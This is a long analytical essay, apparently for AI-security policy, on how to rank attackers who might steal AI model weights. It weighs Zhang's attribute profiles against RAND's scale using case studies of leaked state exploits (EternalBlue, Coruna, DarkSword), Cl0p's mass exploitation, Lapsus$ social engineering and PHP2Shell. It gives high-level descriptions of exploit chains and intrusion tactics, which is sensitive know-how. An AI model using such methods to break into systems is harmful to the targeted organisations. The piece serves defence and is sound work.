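The ability to steal a model and the benefit from having it are separate attributes, and the people most able to steal a model may not be those who would benefit most. In a policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind argues that the people whom a model would help most with biological or chemical weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to be as great a theft threat as RAND's OC3 groups. This argument is weaker if a capable thief might sell or publish the weights.

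Zhang's matrix would need changes before a developer could use it to protect weights. Its first attribute measures skill with AI models rather than skill at breaking into networks. Its top tier for time begins at six months, so an OC4 operation that lasts a year and an OC5 operation that lasts several would both fall in that tier.

Access is a bigger problem. Zhang places an insider's privileges in the second tier of operational infrastructure, below attackers who own dedicated facilities. This order makes sense for weapons work, where someone with a private laboratory has more freedom than someone who borrows a university's. For stealing weights, the same order would put a researcher with a login below a criminal gang with its own servers.

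### Adding the attributes together

A third approach measures several attributes and then adds them up. Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. Its evaluators rate how demanding an attack is, which the standard calls attack potential. According to Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), they consider five factors:

- how long the attack takes
- how much expertise it needs
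- how much the attacker must know about the product
- how much opportunity the attacker needs to reach the product
- what equipment it needs

The evaluator assigns points to each factor, and the total places the attack in a band. To certify a product, the evaluator acts as an attacker with Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attack potential and tries to break it. If the target level is Moderate and the evaluator finds a flaw that only a High attacker could exploit, the product can still pass, but the report lists the flaw as a remaining weakness.

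Very different attackers can have the same total score. The points below are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 5, where a higher number means the attacker is stronger in that attribute.

| Factor | Outside team | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 5 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the system | 1 | 5 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 5 |
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **13** |

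A defence that stops one may not stop the other, even though their totals are equal. Shorter login sessions and faster software updates might hinder the team but would barely affect the employee.

Adding points works best when one strength can replace another. An expert may need a week to break a device that would take a less skilled engineer three months, so it is reasonable to let expertise and time offset each other. Other strengths are less able to make up for a lack of opportunity. If the weights are on an isolated network that an attacker has no way to reach, extra equipment may achieve nothing.

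Even so, the method is still in use. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adapts it for the European Union's certification scheme. It may remain workable partly because evaluators examine a defined product, often with a sample in front of them, so they can judge the factors for a particular attack. A developer of AI models, by contrast, has to consider a whole organisation, including its staff and suppliers.

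Common Criteria also preserves much of the detail that the total leaves out, because the evaluator must report all five factors and their points for each weakness, as well as the result. An AI developer could similarly state one level in its public policy and use the separate attributes in its internal plans.

### More attributes, more judgement

Describing an attacker by six attributes requires six judgements instead of one, and each can be wrong. Zhang's own examples show how easily this happens. Zhang gives the lone researcher a 2 for technical sophistication, although the researcher has minimal experience beyond consumer AI products, which matches the description of the first tier. Zhang gives the criminal group, which rents its infrastructure, a 3, although that tier is for attackers who own and control theirs.

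The corrections don't change the conclusion here. With the researcher's sophistication scored 1 and the group's infrastructure scored 2, each attacker is still ahead on at least one attribute. In a closer case, one wrong tier could make two attackers look incomparable when one clearly ranks higher, or the reverse.

Independent experts can also disagree about which attributes to include. Zhang points to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. A 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six rating agencies and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between their ratings. Differences in what the agencies chose to assess accounted for 38 percent of the divergence. A shared list of attributes could remove that part, but most of the divergence had other causes.

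The choice of attributes affects how many attackers are incomparable. Splitting money into cash and credit changes nothing if the two always move together, but adding an independent attribute halves the share of pairs that can be ranked. Someone who disliked single scales could therefore discredit any of them by adding enough attributes, most of which might have no bearing on security.

Each attribute also involves a ranking of its own, because it combines different things. "Skill" covers finding software flaws, deceiving staff and opening locks, and the best person at one may be bad at another. "Access" might mean a badge for the building or permission to read the weights. A critic could object that profiles only repeat the original ranking problem within each attribute, since every attribute could be divided in the same way.

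An attribute is worth listing separately only if two attackers who differ on it alone call for different defences. Access meets this test because a company uses different controls to restrict its own staff than to keep strangers out. Legal power over a supplier also meets it, because a software update cannot release the supplier from a court order. Having $500,000 rather than $400,000 probably does not, and neither does most of the detail in a 29-tier matrix. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 profiles, too many for any security team to plan for separately.

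### Measuring whether the attributes go together

Existing data mostly cover one attribute at a time. Zhang set the tiers for time using a database of terrorism cases in the United States, but only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable timing information. For hacking, Zhang used figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 6 percent stayed for more than a year. The terrorism data measure preparation time, while Mandiant's figures measure time after the break-in, which depends on the victim's alertness as well as the intruder's patience.

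The data on money come from yet another set of attackers. They include a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe and a report that the ransomware gang Conti spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. Conti's figure covers a whole organisation, so it isn't comparable with RAND's budgets for single operations. More importantly, calculating a correlation between money and time requires data on both for the same attackers.

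A useful dataset would record, for each operation, how many people took part, what they spent, how long they prepared, which flaws they used, and what access they had at the start. Court records, leaked internal messages and investigations of break-ins could each supply some of this. Researchers would need to rate each attribute without seeing the others, because inferring a large budget from clever code, for example, would make skill and money appear to go together even if they don't.

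The dataset should also include failed attacks. Suppose attackers succeed if they have either plenty of money or good access, and fail if they have neither. Any successful attacker without plenty of money must then have good access. An analyst who studied only successful attacks could conclude that poorer attackers tend to have better access, even if money and access were unrelated among all attackers. That mistake would make a single scale for ranking attackers look worse than it is.

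The records should also show which defences each attacker met and which it got past. If attackers with little money but good access kept defeating systems that had stopped richer outsiders, this would be stronger evidence for profiles than any correlation. If such cases were rare, the incomparable pairs might not matter much in practice.

Even a small dataset could help estimate the correlations. If 30 representative operations showed a correlation of 0.5 between two attributes, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. That range is wide, but it would rule out a correlation of 0.9, at which about two-thirds of pairs of attackers could be ranked on six attributes.

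## Whether state hacking tools stay with states

Of the attributes used to rank attackers, tools are the most likely to be found without the others, because software is easy to copy. A criminal group that gets hold of a state's exploit can break into the same computers, even though it can't copy the state's legal powers or its hundred trained staff. If this happens often, budget and headcount are poor guides to what an attacker can do, which makes RAND's scale less reliable because it depends heavily on both. The problem is much smaller if state tools reach criminals only after the tools have stopped working on well-maintained systems.

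### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools that it claimed to have taken from the Equation Group, a team of hackers that most researchers link to the US National Security Agency (NSA). As proof, the Shadow Brokers released some of the tools for free. One was an exploit for Cisco firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of a company's network. Cisco confirmed that it had not known about the flaw and had no fix ready, so for a time anyone could download a working zero-day exploit.

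The auction attracted little money, and nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released an update that fixed several flaws in Windows file sharing. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published exploits for those flaws. In May, Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and that the agency had used the best-known of the exploits, EternalBlue, for more than five years.

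EternalBlue attacks the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) traces the flaw to an arithmetic error, in which Windows puts a large number into a space meant for a smaller one. A malformed message can exploit this error to run the attacker's code without the computer's owner clicking on anything. The code then installs DoublePulsar, a hidden way back into the machine. DoublePulsar accepts only three commands: confirm that it is there, run more code, and remove itself.

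Check Point Research saw the first large wave of attacks on 21 April, a week after the release. Within another three weeks, DoublePulsar was on more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries. It was unclear whether one attacker or several had installed it.

WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread itself between computers, followed on 12 May. By most counts, it infected between 200,000 and 300,000 computers, and damage estimates ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

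NotPetya began on 27 June with a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and a related leaked exploit, but it also used stolen passwords to reach computers whose owners had installed Microsoft's update. The leak therefore caused only part of the damage.

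### Other states and ordinary criminals

WannaCry and NotPetya are the best-known examples of stolen state tools causing harm, and the governments that investigated them attributed both to states rather than ordinary criminals. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers. If these attributions are right, one state's tools passed to another in both cases. The cases suggest that an OC4 operation can sometimes use an OC5 tool, but they are not evidence about OC3.

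At least one other state-linked group had similar tools before the leak. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had used a version of DoublePulsar since March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tool after observing an NSA attack. A state can lose exclusive control of a tool by using it, which is one reason to save the best ones for important targets.

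The clearest evidence of criminal use comes from currency miners, programs that secretly use a victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. Proofpoint, another security company, found that a miner called Adylkuzz had been spreading through EternalBlue and DoublePulsar since at least 2 May 2017, and perhaps since 24 April. That was 10 to 18 days after the leak, and before WannaCry. Proofpoint estimated that Adylkuzz had reached hundreds of thousands of computers. Adylkuzz also blocked file sharing on them, so it may have protected some from WannaCry.

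Smominru, a second miner that spread with EternalBlue, controlled more than 526,000 Windows computers by January 2018. Proofpoint calculated that its operators had earned between $2.8 million and $3.6 million since May 2017, or about $5 to $7 per infected computer.

The evidence for ransomware is weaker. In April 2017, the developer of AES-NI, a much smaller ransomware campaign, claimed to be using the leaked NSA tools. Criminals have reasons to boast about this, and the claim does not establish how the infections happened.

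The miners show that criminals can start using a published state tool within weeks, but not that the same criminals could have broken into a carefully defended company. Mining pays about the same on any computer, so the operators could skip updated computers and infect the rest. Someone who wants a particular developer's weights has to get past that developer's defences.

### Coruna's three users

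EternalBlue reached criminals because someone published it, but a more recent set of tools appears to have changed hands privately. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes these tools, a kit for attacking iPhones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

An iPhone has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits. The first runs code in the web browser, others escape the restrictions around the browser, and another takes control of the core of the operating system. Coruna contained five complete chains, with 23 exploits in total. When someone opened a malicious web page, the kit checked the phone's model and software version and chose the exploits that would work on it.

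Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked three successive users during 2025:

| When | User | Intended victims |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | A small number of chosen targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | A group in China seeking money | Anyone with a vulnerable iPhone who opened one of many fake finance websites |

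The group in China used Coruna to install software that searched for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. iVerify, a company that checks phones for spyware, estimated that at least 42,000 devices were affected, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. iVerify (2026) described the campaign as the first observed mass exploitation of mobile phones by a criminal group using tools probably built by a state.

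The criminals were less careful than the kit's developers. In one case they deployed a debug version, meant for the developers' testing, which left all the exploits and their internal code names readable. That is how Google's researchers learned the name Coruna. A group that makes this mistake may be far less skilled than the people who built its tools, in which case a single rank could not accurately describe both its skill and its tools.

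Researchers are less certain who built Coruna than who used it. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compares the kit with the code from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company found on its own employees' iPhones and exposed in 2023. One of Coruna's five exploits for the core of iOS is an updated version of an exploit from that campaign, and the other four share its underlying code. Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author wrote the core exploits in both Coruna and Operation Triangulation.

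The Russian government blamed Triangulation on the United States, and the NSA declined to comment. Comments in Coruna's code are in native English, and an iVerify co-founder told CyberScoop that some resembled the inside jokes of American defence programmers. iVerify also told CyberScoop there was "some evidence" that the tool was a leaked US government framework, but its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states without qualification that the United States built it. Google's researchers did not say who built Coruna. The shared code is good evidence that Coruna began as an espionage tool, but the evidence that Americans built it is circumstantial.

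### DarkSword

A second iPhone hacking kit, DarkSword, spread in a similar way. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), it combined six flaws to take over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and attackers had exploited three of them as zero-days. In November 2025, an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia. One customer of a Turkish surveillance company used it in Turkey that month, and another used it in Malaysia in January 2026. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna in Ukraine was using DarkSword there by December 2025.

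Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) calls the DarkSword kit "probably government designed", but some of its users didn't fully understand it. A suspected Russian group left a code comment suggesting it didn't know whether one setting was still necessary. A group in Saudi Arabia used a loader that chose the wrong exploit for some versions of iOS. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought all the users had adapted the same basic code to their own needs.

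DarkSword's code later appeared on GitHub, where programmers share software. By August 2026, seven or eight independent groups were using it, according to *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site.

*Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that criminals using Coruna or DarkSword now account for about 75 percent of the iPhone infections iVerify detects. The company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers and 0.7 per 1,000 in companies. *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* (Antipov, 2026) notes that these rates describe people who use iVerify's products, not all iPhone owners.

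iVerify also estimates that a large company with 61,000 employees would have 65 infections a year. That number matches the consumer rate (61 × 1.07 ≈ 65). The lower rate it found in companies would give about 43.

Most of the infected phones at companies belonged to ordinary employees rather than executives. This matters more to an AI developer than the stolen cryptocurrency, because an infected phone may contain work passwords and messages that help an intruder get closer to the model weights, even though the weights aren't on the phone.

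The criminals have also improved how they deliver the kits. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) describe an operation that buys online ads and infects vulnerable iPhones when their owners open the page behind an ad. Between May and November 2026, they tied more than 480 web domains to the operation, with targets in over 47 countries. The operators are skilled at advertising and at tracking which ad led to which stolen wallet, but they did not write the original exploits.

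### The market in second-hand exploits

Google's researchers don't know how Coruna passed from one user to the next, but they suspect "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". A US criminal case is direct evidence that people sell stolen state tools.

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, an exploit-development unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026.

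On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian broker Operation Zero. The Treasury, quoted by MeriTalk, said the firm acquired at least eight tools stolen from an American company and sold them to "at least one unauthorized user". It did not name that buyer, so it is not known whether the tools reached criminals.

The prices were low enough to matter for a ranking based on budgets. Prosecutors put the total at up to $4 million, or at most $500,000 for each component. An OC3 operation, which has a budget of up to $1 million, could buy two at that price. However, the broker would presumably charge its own customers more, and a component may be only one part of an exploit chain. Williams's employer put its loss at $35 million, many times what he received. A thief can sell cheaply because someone else paid to develop the tools, so a buyer's budget may be a poor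 guide to how good its tools are.

The contracts also included regular payments for continued support, which suggests that the broker expected the tools to need maintenance. A criminal who downloads a leaked exploit gets no such support and may be unable to repair it when the target's software changes.

There is no public evidence that Williams sold Coruna. The Justice Department hasn't specified which exploits he stole, as Lawfare notes, and its account of his sentence doesn't mention the kit. The dates are compatible with a link. He stole exploits for three years starting in 2022, Coruna's developers added support for new Apple chips in late 2023, and a suspected Russian group was using the kit by mid-2025. But a surveillance company's customer had Coruna before that group did, and the dates would also fit a different theft or an ordinary sale. The Williams case still shows that tools built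 for the United States and its allies can reach a Russian reseller.

### What a patch takes away

Defenders of a single scale can reasonably reply that a leaked exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and customers have installed the fix. RAND already scores attacks on flaws with available patches as feasible for amateurs. A criminal's use of EternalBlue against an out-of-date computer therefore fits the scale, even though the exploit came from a state.

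The dates support this reply:

| Tool | Earlier state or surveillance use | When a fix was available | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | More than five years by the NSA, according to Nakashima and Timberg | 14 March 2017 | By 2 May 2017 |
| Coruna | First seen in February 2025 | 22 January 2024 for the newest browser flaw | End of 2025 |
| DarkSword | First seen in November 2025 | By March 2026 for all six flaws | Widespread by November 2026 |

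In all three cases, the known criminal use came after a fix existed. The newest browser flaw that Coruna exploited had been fixed for 13 months when Google's researchers first saw the kit, and for almost two years when the group in China used the kit widely. The kit did not work against the latest version of iOS. These dates suggest that the flaws were old by the time criminals used them, although one researcher wrote on social media that "lowly cybercriminals" had been using zero-days.

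Microsoft released its update 59 days before WannaCry, but it only helped those who had installed it. A company that took 30 days to install it everywhere would have finished on 13 April 2017, the day before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, while one that took 60 days would have finished on 13 May, the day after WannaCry began. AI developers may find fast updates especially inconvenient if they have to restart thousands of machines during a training run.

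The month of warning was also partly luck. If Nakashima and Timberg are right, Microsoft had a fix ready because the NSA knew about the theft and told the company. The 2016 Cisco exploit became public before there was a fix. An agency also can't warn a software maker about a theft the agency hasn't noticed.

A stolen exploit can remain useful for a long time if no one gives a warning. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that an average of 6.9 years passed between the initial discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. A criminal who used a stolen zero-day on thousands of phones would probably attract attention and shorten its life, but one who used it only to enter a single AI company might keep it secret for years. Most known cases involve conspicuous attacks, so they may understate how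 often criminals have state tools that still work.

Patches also leave a leaked kit's techniques available to attackers. Google's researchers warned that attackers could combine Coruna's methods with newly discovered flaws, and there are signs that someone has tried. Roshan and Stein found a leaked file in which the MoldyRoost operators chose between four kits. One, called GhostWave, reused DarkSword's loader and was meant for iPhones already patched against DarkSword. Part of GhostWave's code was missing, so it is unclear how well it worked. If it worked on fully updated phones, a leaked state tool would have helped criminals get around the patches, and the reply would be much weaker.

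Even then, a criminal syndicate with one leaked, unpatched exploit is within what the scale allows for OC3. A leak of many working exploits at once would be a problem for the ranking, because a large stock of zero-days is one of OC4's clearest advantages. The Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release contained nearly enough Windows exploits to qualify, but Microsoft had already fixed several of them with the same update.

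### Measuring the delay

A few famous leaks can't show how often state tools reach criminals in time to be useful. Researchers would need a list of exploits that states have used, with five dates for each:

- when a state first used it
- when a criminal first had it
- when the software's maker released a fix
- when most organisations had installed the fix
- when a criminal first used it successfully against an organisation that installs updates promptly

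The last date matters most for AI developers. Even one break-in at a well-run technology company could be important evidence about it, while many cryptocurrency miners on neglected office computers would add almost nothing.

The early dates are uncertain because they can show only when someone noticed an attack. Before Symantec's 2019 report, for example, the public record suggested that other groups began using DoublePulsar after the 2017 leak. The report moved the first known reuse more than a year earlier. Detection dates can therefore make tools appear to spread more slowly than they do. They can also make the gap between state and criminal use look shorter than it was, if the state hid its attacks better than the criminals did.

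The list would also have to include tools that never leaked. A developer can reasonably treat Coruna as an exception if states lose one exploit in a thousand, but not if they lose one in ten. Only the agencies and their contractors know the total, but they could publish a rough proportion without naming any tools.

A simple model shows how the proportion and the delay work together. Suppose that two exploits a year leak to criminals, each of which works against a particular developer's systems, and that each remains usable for three months. The average number in criminal hands at any time is then the leak rate multiplied by the usable life:

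2 per year × 0.25 years = 0.5

If the leaks happen independently, the chance that criminals have at least one working exploit at a given moment is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. Cutting the usable life to one month reduces the chance to about 15 percent. These figures are invented, but a developer could replace them with real ones if the data existed. The developer has some control over the usable life because it decides how quickly to install updates, but only once a fix is available.

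## Whether criminals now achieve what was once attributed to states

Some criminals find or buy their own zero-days rather than waiting for a state's tools to leak, and others talk their way into large companies without using an exploit. Security companies have argued since at least 2017 that the best criminals are now as good as states. If so, SL3 may not stop the criminal syndicates it is meant to stop.

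### How mass exploitation works

In mass exploitation, a group uses one flaw against every reachable system that has it. Groups that steal data for ransom usually work in four stages:

1. They obtain a flaw in a product that many organisations connect to the internet.
2. They attack every exposed copy within days, ideally before the maker has a fix.
3. They copy the data that the product holds.
4. Often weeks later, they write to the victims and threaten to publish the data unless they pay.

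File-transfer software suits this method well. Companies use it to send large files to customers and suppliers, so it has to be reachable from the internet, and the valuable files are already on it. The thieves don't need to move deeper into the network, hide there for months, or know in advance who the victims will be.

Cl0p, a Russian-speaking criminal group, has used this method repeatedly. The first four products below transfer files, and the fifth handles business functions such as finance.

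| Product | Attacks | Zero-day? | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion FTA | December 2020 to January 2021 | Yes | Fewer than 100 |
| GoAnywhere MFT | January 2023 | Yes | About 130 |
| MOVEit Transfer | May 2023 | Yes | More than 2,700 |
| Cleo | December 2024 | Yes, after an incomplete fix in October | At least 66 |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | From August 2025 | Yes | Probably more than 100 |

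The counts aren't strictly comparable. Accellion published its own count, the security company Emsisoft compiled the MOVEit figure from public notices and Cl0p's website, and Google estimated the Oracle figure. The GoAnywhere and Cleo figures are Cl0p's claims, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. The MOVEit total also includes many organisations that never ran the software but had a supplier that did.

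Cl0p can be patient. Kroll, which investigates computer break-ins, found signs in old server records that the group had been experimenting with the MOVEit flaw since July 2021, almost two years before it attacked.

Cl0p also targets victims loosely through its choice of which product to exploit. *Cl0p zneužívá opět hromadné krádeže dat, útoky míří na velké firmy*, a news item by s1mply on the Czech site Root.cz, describes the group as systematically picking large organisations and their supply chains. In August 2026 Cl0p named more than 40 alleged victims of attacks through Windchill, which manufacturers use to manage product designs. *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the list included Shell and Philips. *Cl0p Targets 40+ Organizations Through PTC Windchill Flaw* (Paganini, 2026) also attributes the number to Cl0p. A group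 that goes after product designs might well see the value of model weights.

### Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider

Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, was most active from late 2021 to late 2022. It broke into Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft and other large technology companies. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, examined these attacks in its 2023 *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups*.

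The Board found that the attackers relied mainly on cheap, well-known ways of deceiving people. They persuaded phone companies to transfer an employee's number to a phone they controlled, which let them receive the employee's login codes. They sent staff repeated login requests until someone approved one. They also tricked help desks and offered money to insiders.

Lapsus$'s attacks resemble weight theft more closely than Cl0p's do, because Lapsus$ often picked well-known companies and took source code and other secrets. The equipment could be very basic. In September 2022 a 17-year-old on bail broke into Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, from a hotel room. The BBC reported from his trial that he used a mobile phone, the hotel television and an Amazon Fire Stick, a video-streaming device.

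Lapsus$ did not always gain full access to the organisations it broke into. Microsoft acknowledged that the group had taken some source code, but said that the intruders had reached only one account with limited access and that its staff had interrupted them partway through. The Board also found that organisations were especially resilient if they checked logins with an app or a physical token, or quickly noticed suspicious account activity.

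Scattered Spider, another loose group of mostly young English speakers, used similar methods. In the summer of 2022, attackers whom researchers link to the group texted employees of many technology companies links to fake login pages. Employees at Twilio, a communications company, entered their passwords, and the attackers reached customer data. Three employees at Cloudflare, which protects websites, also entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in because Cloudflare required a physical security key as well.

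### The claim that the gap has closed

Mandiant made the best-known version of the claim in March 2017. It wrote in its annual report that the line between the sophistication of certain financial attackers and that of advanced state-sponsored ones "no longer exists" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Nation-state hackers vs cybercriminal gangs*, 2017). During 2016, criminals had started to configure their backdoors (hidden ways back in) separately for each computer, so a defender who found one could no longer find the rest by searching for an exact match.

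Mandiant's claim was narrower than the famous phrase suggests. It was only about how hard "some" financial attackers were to detect and remove, and Mandiant added that states "continue to set a high bar".

An attack cited as evidence of what criminals can do may also turn out to be the work of a state. IBTimes UK described the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank as the most notable recent attack by financial gangs. Two years later, US prosecutors charged a programmer over the theft and alleged that he worked for the North Korean government.

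A column in SecurityWeek makes a different argument, based on the number of groups. There are only about 200 countries, even if some have many hacking teams, but at least tens of thousands of criminal groups. The best few could be excellent even if the average group is unskilled. If one group in 1,000 matched a good state team, 20,000 groups would include 20 that did.

*Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*, a 2024 commentary by Selena Larson for the British defence think tank RUSI, goes further than Mandiant. "Advanced persistent threat" is the industry's usual term for government-backed hackers, and Larson argues that the best criminals now deserve it too. One example is TA577, which sells access to hacked networks. The group used to send documents containing malicious commands, but after Microsoft began blocking those by default, it experimented with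 dozens of other techniques, sometimes testing several on the same day. Larson also notes that states have copied criminals. For example, a suspected Russian espionage group adopted a trick involving fake "prove you are human" tests after criminals had used it.

Larson makes a strong case about criminals' persistence and money, but part of the argument concerns the damage they do, which is a poor measure of their skill. A 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, which investigators linked to Scattered Spider, cost the casino company about $100 million by its own estimate, yet it reportedly began with a phone call to the help desk.

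Attack counts have a similar limitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Mandiant responded to almost four times as many financially motivated intrusions as state-backed ones in 2024. This is a good reason for most companies to worry about criminals first. But the ratio doesn't show which attackers could defeat a strong defence, and it probably understates the share of state attacks, because spies, unlike extortionists, don't announce themselves.

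Larson also argues that criminals can afford to develop sophisticated tools, citing ransomware income of more than $1 billion in 2023 and a forecast that it would rise in 2024. But Chainalysis, which made the forecast, later put the 2024 total lower, at about $814 million. The number of victims has kept growing, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026. Lower payment rates could lead criminals to attack more victims or richer ones, and only attacking richer ones would make them more like states.

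### Breadth is not precision

Cl0p's campaigns show that it can find a way into many companies that have exposed copies of the same product, but not that it could break into a particular company that has none.

A rough calculation shows that a criminal group can breach many companies and still have little chance of breaching a particular one. Suppose 2 percent of companies run a certain product and the group breaches half of them before they install a fix. Out of 100,000 companies, it would breach 1,000, which would be one of the largest campaigns on record. If a particular AI developer is as likely as any other company to run the product, the group's chance of breaching it is only 1 percent. The group would need 69 independent campaigns like this for an even chance of breaching that developer at least once (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50 percent).

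The developer faces more than one group, however. If criminals ran 20 such campaigns a year between them, the developer's annual chance of a breach would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). It can lower this chance by exposing fewer products to the internet. It can also make sure that a breach of its file-transfer server doesn't give access to the weights, since the server itself may hold only less sensitive files, such as invoices.

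Attackers can also break in wherever possible, look through the list of victims, and then concentrate on the interesting ones. Criminals already sort what they steal. Google Threat Intelligence Group found instructions from the ransomware gang Conti telling its members to look for confidential files and company projects, because these gave the gang more leverage in negotiations.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

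Even a serious flaw in very common software doesn't guarantee mass break-ins. About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, developed working exploits for two flaws known as PHP2Shell.

*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers and PHP's maintainers spent months getting fixes for flaws in PHP to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, so many people expected mass hacking. Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline.

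*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP bug in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 22 October more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were still running affected versions, while only about one million were running a fixed one.

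Most attempts failed because of a protection called address space layout randomisation. It moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in the computer's memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address usually fails. Most of the public exploits worked only in a laboratory or with unusual settings. Greig quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thought the protection wasn't a significant barrier to a successful attack but did hinder mass attacks.

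By 26 October there were still no known reports of widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that an attack on a European government agency involved the flaws.

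The clearest successful campaign was much more selective. The security company Dream described an attacker who began with about 19,000 firewalls that were visible on the internet. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Visible on the internet | About 19,000 |
| Online and reporting their software version | About 5,000 |
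| In four chosen countries, with a suitable version | 240 |
| Breached | 24 |
| Linked to the US government and attacked further | 2 |

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives slightly different totals, with 25 breached servers, three of them linked to the government. By either count, the attacker breached about 10 percent of the firewalls it chose. The attacker succeeded partly because it had built its own exploit for one firewall maker's product and combined it with a Linux flaw to take full control.

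Dream suspected a Chinese state-linked group because the attacker used the Chinese language, known Chinese tools and Chinese AI models. Criminals in China might use all of these too. The attacker's focus on government servers is better evidence of espionage, but this case alone can't show that only a state could carry out such an attack.

PHP2Shell is also not a fair test of everything criminals can do. The largest web hosts had a head start, whereas victims of Cl0p's zero-days had little or no warning. The MOVEit flaw let attackers slip commands into database requests in much the same way on every server, while a PHP exploit had to suit each server's memory and settings. Mass exploitation therefore depends on finding a flaw that can be exploited reliably almost everywhere, as well as on the skill to exploit it.

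The danger from PHP continued after October. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the route. But on 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted, which suggests there had been no wave of mass break-ins.

### The label or the scale

RAND's scale can accommodate most of what Cl0p does. OC3 allows for a single zero-day, and a capable group's attack counts as OC2 when it is untargeted or the victim is a low priority. Cl0p's use of zero-days is surprising only if one assumes from the categories' titles that such tools belong to states.

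Mass exploitation makes it unclear what counts as one operation. Suppose Cl0p had bought the MOVEit flaw for $2.5 million, the highest price RAND reports for a zero-day. That is more than twice the OC3 budget, but spread over 2,700 victims it is about $926 each, within the OC1 budget of $1,000. The attack could therefore rank above OC3 or at the bottom of the scale, depending on whether an operation means the whole campaign or the attack on one victim.

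A developer deciding how to protect itself should consider how good an attacker's tools are separately from whether the attacker is targeting it. An attacker who has never heard of the company may still have an excellent exploit, so a company at SL2 shouldn't assume that untargeted attacks use only old flaws. But that attacker will probably move on if the first server holds nothing useful, so the second layer of defence may matter more than the first.

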